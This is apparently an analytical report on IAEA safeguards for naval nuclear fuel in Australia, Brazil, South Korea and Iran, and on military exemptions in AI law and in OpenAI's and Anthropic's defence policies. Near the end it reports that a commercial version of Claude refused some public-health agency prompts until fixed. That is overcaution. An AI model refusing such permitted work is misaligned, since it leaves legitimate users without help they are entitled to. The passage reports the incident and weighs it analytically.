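Inspectors could estimate how much U-235 remains in the fuel if they knew how much energy the reactor had produced, but navies keep this secret. A core containing 500 kg of uranium enriched to 93% starts with 465 kg of U-235. If inspectors know only that the reactor produced between 200,000 and 300,000 megawatt-days of heat, it consumed between 240 and 360 kg of U-235, at 1.2 grams per megawatt-day, and between 105 and 225 kg remains. The uncertainty of 120 kg is almost five significant quantities. Shea notes that the uranium left in such fuel probably remains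 above 20% enrichment, so the IAEA would still count it as HEU.

Dissolving the fuel in a reprocessing plant would allow it to be measured accurately, but Australia has promised not to reprocess. Australia would therefore probably have to account for each reactor as a single sealed item that enters the country and later leaves or goes into storage. Carlson assumed in 2021 that each submarine would go back to its supplier with its fuel. If Australia stores the fuel instead, as Rauf's plan allows, inspectors will have to watch it for much longer.

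### What low-enriched fuel would change

Measured in significant quantities, LEU looks far safer than HEU, though the size of the gap depends partly on how the calculation is done. The size of the core is secret, and estimates vary widely. Rauf used 200 kg in 2023, Guo Xiaobing gives 500 kg, and Rauf's 2026 paper gives 2,000 kg for a Virginia-class boat. If a 150-megawatt reactor burned every atom of U-235 in a 200 kg core, it could run at full power for only 31 days a year over 33 years, which seems too little for a warship. With 2,000 kg it could run at full power for 28 years without stopping, which is far too much. Guo's figure gives 78 days a year, which seems more reasonable.

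Two tonnes is therefore a cautious round number for Australia's eight boats, since Guo's assumption would give four.

| Fuel | U-235 | Significant quantity | Number of significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tonnes at 93% | 1,860 kg | 25 kg | 74 |
| 1 tonne at 19.75% | 198 kg | 75 kg | 2.6 |
| 9.4 tonnes at 19.75% | 1,860 kg | 75 kg | 25 |
| Philippe's LEU core, 1,125 kg at 7% | 79 kg | 75 kg | 1.05 |

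The tonne of LEU in the second row counts for 1/28 as much as the two tonnes of HEU above it, partly because there is half as much uranium and each tonne contains about a fifth as much U-235. But a navy that wants the same energy from LEU needs about the same amount of U-235, as in the third row. The LEU then counts for a third as much as the HEU, because the IAEA's threshold for LEU is higher.

That threshold allows for the further work LEU needs, but it is the same whether or not the state has an enrichment plant. By the standard formula, a plant that left waste at 5% could turn one tonne at 19.75% into about 168 kg at 93%, enough for six bombs, with roughly 1,730 SWU. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year could do this in about four months, whereas it would need just over a year to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium. The state would first have to convert the fuel back into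 gas. LEU is therefore a strong barrier in a country without enrichment and a modest one in a country that makes its own fuel.

The count also leaves out how often the fuel moves. The US Navy expects a 20% core to need three refuellings, so four cores would pass through the factory, the store and the hatch where one does now. Used LEU also contains plutonium, which forms when U-238 absorbs neutrons, while used weapons-grade fuel contains hardly any. Eight kilograms of plutonium make a significant quantity, though a state would need a reprocessing plant to extract it.

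Shea made the fullest case for an LEU-only rule in 2017, proposing it as a bargain for the next NPT review conference. Non-nuclear-weapon states would give up HEU for ships and accept checks on their naval fuel. In return, the states with nuclear navies would move to LEU as soon as practical and open their own naval stocks to verification. The conference failed in 2022, by which time the AUKUS partners had chosen weapons-grade fuel. Shea also wanted no country to use submarines as a reason to acquire enrichment technology. This matters at least as much as the fuel rule, because a state that enriches its own LEU has most of what it needs to make HEU.

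Carlson argues that weapons-grade fuel is acceptable, even an advantage, in a sealed reactor where Australia cannot get at it, but that nobody should supply it to a country that could. This exception for sealed reactors is sensible, though it makes safety depend entirely on the seal. Carlson would also have the IAEA refuse any arrangement under which a non-nuclear-weapon state produces highly enriched uranium. South Korea has chosen low-enriched uranium, which it plans to import and make into fuel itself.

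### Whether the agency can still do its job

Rauf proposed a two-track scheme in November 2025. An open forum under the Board would agree on what paragraph 14 means and on general principles for applying it, and the Secretariat would apply those principles in its confidential talks with Australia and Brazil. Agency experts would develop the measuring methods and publish a technical report containing no secrets. Inspectors would measure the fuel before it left safeguards, rely on seals and checks in port while the boat was in service, and compare the used fuel with the original record at the end.

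The scheme's weakness is that it needs the kind of forum Australia and its partners have rejected, and agreement between governments that already disagree about the basic terms. Rauf also wants the forum to state that neither country's arrangement is a template for others.

The talks with Australia have been more practical. The UK government's *Australia's naval nuclear propulsion AUKUS update to IAEA Board of Governors* (2025) lists advance notice, reporting and verification before nuclear material enters the arrangement. If inspectors actually measure the material at that point, they would have the starting figure that Carlson was prepared to do without. In September 2025 the partners were discussing accounting areas, facilities and sites in the plural, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna. By June 2026 they spoke of one of each.

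Inspectors can do different things at a material balance area, a facility and a site. A material balance area has its own accounts of nuclear material, and a facility is a plant or store whose design the state must declare. Under the additional protocol, a site also includes the buildings around a facility, where inspectors can ask for access and take samples. If the naval base is a material balance area, its accounts could record each reactor arriving and then passing into the Article 14 arrangement. The partners have not disclosed whether a submarine's reactor would return to those accounts when the submarine returns to its berth. The answer would largely determine how often inspectors could check it.

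In the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026), the partners claim that the IAEA will be able to meet its usual objectives of detecting diversion, misuse of declared plants and undeclared activities at every stage of a submarine's life. Rauf answers that the agency loses continuity of knowledge once the fuel goes into a submarine and must re-establish it decades later.

The partners have a good case on misuse and undeclared activities. Inspectors can visit Australian bases and shipyards and take samples, and a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant would be illegal whether or not Australia had nuclear-powered submarines.

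Rauf is right that inspectors will not always know where a submarine's uranium is, but the risk of diversion is limited because nobody can remove the core at sea. The risk is greatest during a long stay in dock, when the boat is easy to find. If opening a sealed reactor takes months, inspectors who check the docked boat every few weeks should notice before anyone has a bomb. Rauf proposes that Australia report any maintenance lasting more than 30 days, so inspectors would know when to visit.

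The partners' claim is therefore believable if the agency measures the fuel before the reactor closes, can identify each submarine and check that its reactor works, and has access to the submarine during long repairs. Without the initial measurement, inspectors could confirm that nobody had opened the reactor, but not that all the uranium was there. The published lists of topics are compatible with all three conditions, but the partners have not confirmed that any of them is in the draft.

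The same claim would be harder to support for a submarine with a refuelling hatch. Philippe expects navies that use hatches to want refuelling done in weeks, so stealing fuel would no longer require a long, conspicuous repair. Inspectors would have to be present whenever the hatch was open, and they would rely more on the fuel being LEU.

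## Brazil, South Korea and Iran claim the same exemption, 2012–2026

Italy and the Netherlands were probably the governments that wanted the NPT to leave room for naval reactors, but neither ever built a nuclear-powered submarine. Canada tried in the 1980s and gave up. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are now negotiating with the IAEA. Iran has talked about nuclear-powered submarines since 2012 and gives them as a reason to keep uranium enriched to 60%. The treaty's negotiators do not seem to have discussed submarines for the four states now claiming the exemption, and those states' fuel supplies have little in common.

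### Brazil's home-built submarine

Brazil has been trying the longest. Its navy, Marinha do Brasil, dates the start of its nuclear programme to 1979. The programme stalled in the 1990s, resumed in 2007 and gained France as a partner in 2008. Since then the nuclear-powered submarine and four conventional ones have together cost about 40 billion reais, according to Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026). In 2023 the navy expected to complete the nuclear-powered submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*, in 2033. By March 2026 the admiral in charge expected it in 2037. Six months later the date was 2038, 13 years late, according to Petrov's *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (2026).

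The part under construction is a land-based prototype of the reactor and propulsion plant at Iperó, in the state of São Paulo. If it works, the navy will build a second reactor and fit it into a hull at Itaguaí, near Rio de Janeiro. Brazil will enrich the fuel itself, to below 20%, and arm the boat only with conventional weapons.

In a working paper for the NPT review conference, Brazil (2022) called the submarine project "fully indigenous and autonomous". Brazil does have its own uranium and enrichment technology, but Rauf records some German help with enrichment and French help with building submarines. In March 2024 the press reported that France would continue to assist the submarine programme. The IAEA asked France for details under France's additional protocol, because Brazil has none. France replied more than five months later that it had worked on the conventional parts of the submarine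 since 2008. In June 2025 the French shipbuilder Naval Group signed a €246.3 million contract for work on an auxiliary building at the prototype site, according to Naval News' *Brazil’s nuclear submarine program advances with new contract for Naval Group*. Although the building is not a reactor, the contract makes it harder to separate conventional help from nuclear help.

### The talks over special procedures

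On 10 December 2021 Brazil told the IAEA that it wanted an arrangement under Article 13 of its safeguards agreement, which corresponds to paragraph 14, according to Grossi's first report on Brazil. It submitted a proposal on 25 May 2022, and talks began the next day. ABACC, the inspectorate that Brazil shares with Argentina, also takes part. In November 2022 the agency presented its own concept, designed to protect sensitive information.

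Estadão's *Brasil não abre mão de sigilo de reator de submarino* reported in 2023 that the agency wanted to inspect the submarine's reactor as it inspects civil plants, and that Brazil refused. Admiral Petronio de Aguiar, then in charge of the programme, said that Brazil accepted inspections but would not reveal what the submarine could do. He contrasted Brazil, which has its own reactor, with Australia, which will receive a closed package. This contrast helps Brazil less than he implied, because inspectors have far more to check in a country that enriches uranium, makes fuel and reloads reactors than in one that receives a sealed unit. But Brazil can decide for itself which secrets to share with inspectors, while Australia needs the consent of two allies.

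Since 2023 the talks have concentrated on the prototype. Grossi's November 2024 report on Brazil lists four meetings, a workshop on planning for inspection at the design stage, and updated design information that Brazil supplied in September 2024. That month inspectors also tested a procedure for checking the building without seeing its sensitive parts. Article 13 covers prototypes as well as submarines, so the special procedures will probably apply at Iperó first. The site suits a trial because the reactor stays in one place and inspectors can return whenever the terms allow. By November 2025 Brazil and the agency had sped up the talks and inspectors were checking the design regularly, according to Japan's *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Shimizu, 2025).

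The agency should closely examine Brazil's plans for its used fuel. Under the 2022 paper, the fuel would go into a cooling pool and then into dry storage, "whereupon" it returns to ordinary safeguards. On a literal reading, the special procedures would continue while the fuel cools, which usually takes years. That would stretch Article 13, which applies only while material is "used for" propulsion. Rauf expects Brazil to refuel every seven to ten years or sooner, so the pool would hold used fuel for much of the submarine's life. Ordinary safeguards ought to resume when the fuel leaves the reactor.

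Brazil also described propulsion in two ways in the same paper. It listed propulsion among the "non-proscribed military activities" that its safeguards agreement allows, and later recalled that its treaty with Argentina treats propulsion as a peaceful use. Brazil needs the second description at home because its constitution permits nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes.

Brazil submitted another working paper under almost the same title in March 2026, according to the conference's document list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. On 5 May Brazil's delegate told the conference that there should be "no one-size-fits-all approach" to naval propulsion. Brazil (2026) also maintained that its submarine poses no proliferation risk, since it will carry conventional arms and run on LEU. That is too strong, because although LEU fuel is less useful to a thief, the larger worry is that the plant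 producing it could be reconfigured to make bomb material. Aguiar acknowledged in 2023 that the navy would have to enrich on a larger scale for the submarine and take more care to prevent proliferation. In Brazil's favour, all its navy's nuclear plants are under safeguards, and Brazil says no other country's military plants are.

Brazil told the same conference that nobody may make an additional protocol a condition of using a treaty right. Brazil is legally correct, because Article 13 contains no such condition. But the protocol is the agency's main tool for finding a secret enrichment plant, and Brazil has the skills to build one. Rauf wants Brazil to ratify a protocol. Otherwise, he would write similar rights into the technical annexes of its safeguards agreement, including access to any place connected with the submarine and sampling wherever nuclear work might occur. This would give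 inspectors much of what they need without forcing Brazil to accept a protocol as a condition.

### South Korea's imported uranium

South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines became official through a deal with the United States. President Trump and President Lee Jae Myung met on 29 October 2025, and a White House fact sheet released in November recorded American approval for the submarines. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025), the United States also promised to support the process leading to civil uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Trump had announced that the submarines would be built in Philadelphia, but the plan Seoul published in May 2026 has them built in South Korea. The first should be launched in the mid-2030s and enter service a few years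 later.

South Korea will import LEU and make it into fuel at home, for reactors that it will also design and build. Enrichment, the most dangerous step, will happen abroad, as in Australia's case. But the uranium will pass through a South Korean fuel factory, and neither paragraph 14 nor the drafters' unwritten agreement settles when safeguards stop there. Australia will not make fuel, so Brazil's or South Korea's arrangement will have to settle this.

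The South Korean government also wants "long-cycle operation" to minimise refuelling, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines* (2026). That favours fuel enriched close to the 20% limit for LEU. If the American promise leads to a South Korean enrichment plant, limiting submarines to LEU will be a weaker barrier to a bomb, even if the plant never handles submarine fuel.

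South Korea told the IAEA on 16 June 2026 that it intended to seek an Article 14 arrangement. It gave formal notice on 2 September and held the first technical consultation on 8 October, according to HeadTopics' *IAEA, 한국 핵추진잠수함 사업에 '만족' 표하며 첫 보고서 공개*, a Korean news summary. At that meeting the agency suggested that Seoul consider "possible transparency measures". In November, in his first report on the programme, Grossi wrote that he was "satisfied with the level of engagement" and confirmed that South Korea had met its reporting duties. He added that every year since 2007 the agency had concluded that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, the Korea JoongAng Daily reported.

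South Korea's record before 2007 was worse. Rauf recalls that in 2004 the agency's Director General told the Board that the country had carried out undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments, a "matter of serious concern". South Korea's additional protocol was already in force by then, and nearly two decades of favourable conclusions have followed. Still, Grossi's satisfaction concerns reports and meetings about a submarine that has no final design.

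In June Grossi said the main difficulty was making sure the uranium that left harbour is still there when the boat returns, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns*. The technical talks will continue throughout 2027.

At the November Board meeting China objected to these talks much as it had to Australia's, and the American ambassador, Wells Griffith, replied that they fell within the agency's existing authority, according to VOA. The Americans are right about authority, since each safeguards agreement requires the state and the agency to make the arrangement between them. China's objection to weapons-grade fuel also does not apply here, and no supplier had yet agreed to transfer anything. But China's request for common definitions is stronger than in the Australian case, because the point at which a fuel factory becomes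 military matters for Brazil, South Korea and any later applicant, and governments could discuss it without seeing any country's reactor.

### American fuel needs separate permission

An IAEA arrangement would suspend inspections but leave a supplier's conditions in place, so it would not by itself let South Korea put American uranium in a submarine. Washington's civil nuclear agreement with Seoul, like its other agreements of that kind, bars military use of uranium sold for power stations. The 2025 fact sheet likewise supports enrichment only for "peaceful uses".

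A brief from the Asan Institute, a research centre in Seoul, lists three steps that remain after the summit deal. First, the American president must formally determine that providing the technology promotes the "common defense and security" of the United States. The two governments must then sign a naval propulsion agreement, separate from their civil one, to cover the transfer and the protection of secrets. Finally, South Korea must conclude its arrangement with the IAEA. Australia's suppliers took a similar route with their 2025 treaty. Seoul has American consent to build submarines with fuel enriched below 20%, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026), but it still needs the naval propulsion agreement.

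The American fuel supply and South Korea's consultations with the IAEA depend on each other. A South Korean official told the Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not provide nuclear material if the consultations went badly. The IAEA cannot finish designing its checks until it knows what fuel the submarines will use and in what form it will arrive. By late November the American and South Korean governments had not held security talks on the deal since 2–3 June, according to HeadTopics. South Korea could look for another supplier, but Australia and Canada, two large uranium exporters, also forbid military use of the uranium they sell.

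### Iran's uranium

In June 2012 an Iranian admiral announced that the navy had begun designing a nuclear-powered submarine. In December 2016, after the US Congress extended sanctions, President Hassan Rouhani ordered Iran's atomic energy organisation to plan nuclear propulsion for ships. Early in 2018 Iran informed the IAEA that it had decided to build naval nuclear propulsion in the future. Iran is not known to have built a naval reactor.

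In November 2026 Iran revived the idea as a reason to keep its enriched uranium. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told the Lebanese channel Al Mayadeen that Iran needed the material "to design ships and submarines that work on nuclear energy". Russia had offered to remove the uranium, but Iran told Russia it would use the material itself, according to The Korea Times' *Iran will not allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country*. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear plants in June 2025.

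That stock contained about 265 kg of U-235, or ten and a half significant quantities, which matches the agency's estimate of enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. This is little more than half the U-235 in one American submarine core, assuming 500 kg of weapons-grade uranium per submarine, the figure a Chinese analyst used for Australia. Diluted to 7%, the stock would fill at least three of the small LEU cores in Philippe's model. Iran could therefore remove the immediate bomb risk by diluting the uranium, while keeping all of it at home and preserving a naval option. Rezaei did not offer this in the reported remarks. Designing a ship does not require 60% uranium either. Brazil's navy has been able to enrich uranium since 1988, and its prototype reactor is still unfinished.

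Iran's safeguards agreement follows the model, so Iran could in principle invoke paragraph 14. The table shows Iran's status on each condition.

| Condition of paragraph 14 | Iran's position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The use is nuclear, military and not explosive | Met, if the uranium does go into ship reactors |
| The state informs the IAEA before withdrawing material | Only a general notice in 2018, which did not concern this stock |
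| The use breaks no earlier peaceful-use promise under IAEA safeguards | No declaration made for this stock |
| Nobody will use the material in explosives while safeguards are off | Only Iran's general promise under the NPT |
| The state and the agency agree on an arrangement | None |
| The agency knows the quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material | Not met even for material that should still be under safeguards |

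The last row is the most serious. Paragraph 14 lets a state remove uranium from the agency's accounts by an agreed procedure, so the accounts have to be right first. Iran has not told the agency how much of the stock survived or where it is, and has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, according to The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. In March 2026 Grossi thought a little over 200 kg remained in tunnels at Isfahan and some more at Natanz. The IAEA (2025) reported that Iran had stopped applying the additional protocol in February 2021, so inspectors also lack the wider access that would help them look for the rest.

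Iran can fairly answer that the attacks caused much of this. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and the bombs hit plants under safeguards. Brazil warned the 2026 review conference that treating such plants as legitimate targets would gravely weaken the logic of verification. But the attacks do not explain why Iran has since withheld its own account of the material. The rule that bars the agency from approving military activities would not help Iran either, because the agency could refuse an arrangement on the ground that it cannot verify how much material there was at the start.

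Another Iranian official said on 24 November that the uranium would stay in the country under IAEA supervision, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Irã não pretende levar urânio enriquecido para fora do país* (2026). This need not contradict Rezaei, since ordinary safeguards still apply to uranium that is in storage and not yet in a submarine. Giving inspectors access to it would be a good first step.

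Rezaei made his statement while refusing to send the uranium abroad, so it reads more like an argument for keeping the stock than a request to use the exemption. Even *Iran's Big 'NO' to Transfer of Enriched Nuclear Material*, a Tehran Times account sympathetic to the government, cites analysts who regard the stock as bargaining leverage. The naval argument is useful in such a negotiation because the NPT allows submarine reactors, so critics cannot reject the purpose outright.

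### Whether AUKUS set the precedent

China describes South Korea's programme as following AUKUS. Rauf wrote in InDepthNews that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements will set precedents for every later applicant. The dates support only part of the case against AUKUS.

| State | Earliest plans | First approach to the IAEA about the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1979 | December 2021 |
| Iran | 2012 | None, apart from the general notice of 2018 |
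| South Korea | 2003 (a secret project, dropped in 2004) | June 2026 |
| Australia | September 2021 | September 2021 |

Brazil's and Iran's programmes predate AUKUS, so it cannot have given them the idea. Brazil started its programme 42 years before AUKUS and secured Article 13 in 1991. Iran announced its submarine nine years before AUKUS and began enriching to 60% in April 2021, five months before it. AUKUS could at most have affected timing. Brazil wrote to the IAEA 12 weeks after the AUKUS announcement, but this may be a coincidence, since the project was by then advanced enough to need a licence.

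The case is stronger for South Korea, because AUKUS changed what Washington would do for its allies. The United States quietly opposed Canada's plan for nuclear-powered submarines in the 1980s, but once it had agreed to supply Australia, refusing South Korea became harder to justify. South Korea's interest in such submarines predates AUKUS. President Roh Moo-hyun's government approved a secret project in 2003 and dropped it a year later, and HeadTopics traces the present plan to Moon Jae-in's presidency (2017–2022). But the plan became a programme only after the United States approved it in 2025.

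It is still unclear which state will set the precedent for inspection. Brazil submitted its proposal a year before Australia's formal talks began, and Rauf reports that Brazil's discussions had made more initial progress. Brazil is also the closer model for South Korea, as both will make fuel and build reactors at home. Australia supports the same confidential process for Brazil that it wants for itself. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia's Permanent Mission in Vienna opposed any "parallel processes" among governments.

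AUKUS is useful to Iran mainly as an argument. If Australia may hold weapons-grade uranium for submarines, Iran can ask why enriching to 60% is too much. The cases differ because Australia will receive sealed reactors, has no enrichment plant and accepts the additional protocol, while Iran can enrich uranium and has not accounted for what it has. But this difference will answer Iran's argument only if Australia's arrangement requires sealed reactors, no enrichment and the additional protocol.

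## Military exemptions in AI rules, 2024–2026

AI rules already include provisions on military use, and most of these resemble one of the nuclear rules. The European Union, the Council of Europe and the UN General Assembly have excluded military AI from their rules, much as Euratom excludes materials for defence. Two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, instead ban a short list of government uses, much as the NPT bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses.

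A legal reference to military purposes can ban them or exempt them. The IAEA's Statute forbids them, while an AI law that excludes them from its scope leaves an army free to do whatever other laws allow.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates the AI systems that companies sell and organisations use in the EU, with stricter duties for systems that could seriously harm people. Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors doing such work as well as armed forces.

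Many AI systems have both civilian and military uses. Recital 24, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the Act's reasons, covers what happens when a system moves from one use to the other. The table is based on the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*.

| Case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for military use | No |
| A company sells a system for civilian use, and an army adopts it | Not to the army's use, even if the army changes nothing in the system |
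| A relief agency or police force takes over an army's system | Yes, and the new user must make sure that the system complies |
| A company sells the same system for both purposes | Yes, to the company; the army's use stays outside |

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act lasts only as long as the defence use, as does the one in Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty. But Euratom's exclusion begins when material is specially processed for defence, and an AI system needs no such processing. An army can start using a civilian system by opening an account, and Article 2(3) does not require it to tell anyone. A hospital and an army can also run the same model at the same time, so the Act has to classify each use of a model. Euratom can classify each batch of uranium, because a batch is in only one place at a time.

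The rule on mixed purposes limits the military exemption. A company that sells its system to civilians has to meet the Act's requirements however armies use it. The exemption still covers armies' own conduct and any system that a company builds only for the military.

The scope of the AI Act's military exemption is unclear. A diagnostic program in a military hospital, for example, could count as military or as medical. Australia's uranium agreement with China lists exceptions for cases like this, but the AI Act does not. While the Act was still a draft, ECNL (2022), a European legal group that works for non-profit organisations, observed that the EU's basic treaty uses "military" and "defence" side by side as if they meant different things. The final Act uses both words without defining either.

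The recital gives two reasons for the exclusion. Member states keep sole responsibility for national security under the EU's basic treaty, and security work has its own operational needs and national rules. For the use of lethal force, the legislators considered public international law the "more appropriate legal framework".

The national security part of the AI Act's exemption has drawn the most criticism, and it has no counterpart in Euratom's exclusion, which covers only defence. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that national security, which is outside the Act, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which is inside it. A government could escape the rules on a police system by relabelling it as a national security tool. Statewatch's *Cop out*, a critique of the Act's security exemptions, warns that AI may give biased policing "a veneer of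 technical objectivity and fairness".

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. The EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, also took part in the negotiations. Parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

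The convention has separate exemptions for national security and national defence. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), a party need not apply the convention to AI that protects its national security, but it must still follow international law, and any interference with human rights must have a legal basis and be proportionate. Defence falls outside the convention altogether. The drafters copied a phrase for that clause from the organisation's own Statute, which excludes defence from its remit. The defence exemption therefore reflects the limits of the Council of Europe's powers, and the report contains no argument that military AI needs less control.

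The convention's national security exemption applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security, so a system used partly for national security is still covered in its other uses. The report does not repeat this for defence, but it is natural to read the defence exemption the same way. If an army adopted a civilian translation system, the convention would not apply to the army's use but would still apply to everyone else's.

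*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the convention's national security clause a "blanket exemption". The explanatory report supports a narrower reading, but it is not, by its own terms, an authoritative interpretation, so a government could choose the broader one.

### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and an annual Global Dialogue where governments discuss how to govern AI. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits the activities of both to "the non-military domain".

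This limit widened during the negotiations. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), an early draft of the resolution from June, mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The draft of 24 June stated that the resolution itself "does not touch" AI for military purposes. By 17 July the text applied the limit to everything the panel and the dialogue do, and the Assembly adopted that wording. The resolution gives no reason for the limit.

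The resolution does not define the non-military domain either, or mention systems with both civilian and military uses. If the panel wanted to report how often a model misidentifies buildings in satellite images, for example, the finding would be equally relevant to mapping floods and choosing targets. The panel could presumably publish the error rate, since the research is civilian, but not assess what the errors mean for an air force.

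The UN discusses military AI separately. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain", just as the civilian resolution excludes military AI. It covers the whole life of AI "applied in the military domain", including design, so it could cover a civilian model that an army adopts. Together the two resolutions leave no obvious gap. But the panel of scientists belongs to the civilian side, so governments discussing military AI cannot ask it for an assessment.

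### Whether the exclusions leave out what matters most

Critics of these exemptions argue that AI laws exist to protect people from harmful errors and abuse, and that armies and intelligence services are likely to make the errors with the gravest consequences. In the EU, an employer using AI to sort job applications has legal duties that an air force using AI to sort targets does not.

The Council of Europe's report and the EU's recital both state that international law still applies to military AI. This is correct, since the laws of war forbid attacks on civilians whatever software an army uses. But those laws mostly cover what armies do, while the AI Act also regulates earlier steps, such as how a developer tests and documents a system. National rules can impose such duties on military developers, but the Act does not.

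The legislators' better defence is that their powers were limited. The EU could not easily regulate its members' armies, and the Council of Europe's Statute excludes defence from its remit. Exemptions also helped governments agree. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes those in the convention as the usual ones "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". France likewise joined Euratom only because it could keep its weapons programme. The critics are right about the gap, but governments are more to blame than the drafters, because they have not agreed on binding rules for military AI elsewhere.

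### OpenAI's move to a narrower ban

OpenAI's usage policies once barred "military and warfare" uses by name, a rule close to the IAEA Statute's. OpenAI dropped that phrase in January 2024, according to Sumability's short news summary, *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*. It kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. The stated purpose of the change was to allow work such as tools that protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack. In its own log of changes, OpenAI mentions only that the policies became clearer and more specific to each service.

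OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. They forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons, so for ordinary customers the ban is wider than the NPT's. OpenAI allows national security and intelligence work only after reviewing and approving it. The company may also exempt chosen partners from some of its bans, case by case. American nuclear law likewise has a strict rule for ordinary buyers and a separate route for allies.

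OpenAI took that separate route with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This is looser than the red line, because a government can change its policy. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The passage cites the relevant directive by its date, January 2023, but gives no date for "Department policy".

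OpenAI relies more on technical control. It runs the models in the cloud on its own terms rather than installing them on devices in the field, where a weapon might use them. Its software checks how the department uses the models, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. These checks could catch a banned use, which a contract alone cannot do. Keeping models in the cloud stops a drone from carrying one, but would not by itself stop a model from recommending targets to the people who send the drone.

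OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) supports legislation on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and other high-risk military uses. In July the company published general principles for government and national security work and argued that the hardest questions belong to "the democratic process".

### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The terms therefore resembled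 the NPT, which bars non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear weapons but does not ban all military uses of nuclear material, such as naval propulsion.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible what existing law "was not written to address", so a use could be lawful and still go too far.

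The two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who should decide on them. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But at a meeting in February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Paragraph 14 protects states in much the same way, by giving the IAEA no power to approve the military activity, although nuclear suppliers do set limits on use.

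On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in defence work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, said the department could not have a company with "a different policy preference that is baked into the model", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

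Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

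The two courts differed partly because they were applying different statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California court read its statute as requiring a hostile motive, while the Washington court did not read that requirement into the other statute. The dissenting judge in Washington thought both statutes required a hostile motive.

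The courts also weighed different kinds of control. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that once Claude is running in classified systems, the company cannot switch it off or see how the military uses it. The government dropped its claim to the contrary, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the Washington judges thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

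This history shows a drawback of each method. A restriction in a contract cannot stop a model in the middle of an operation, but the supplier cannot tell whether the customer is complying with it. A restriction trained into the model needs no monitoring, but it can block the wrong people, in this case public health researchers.

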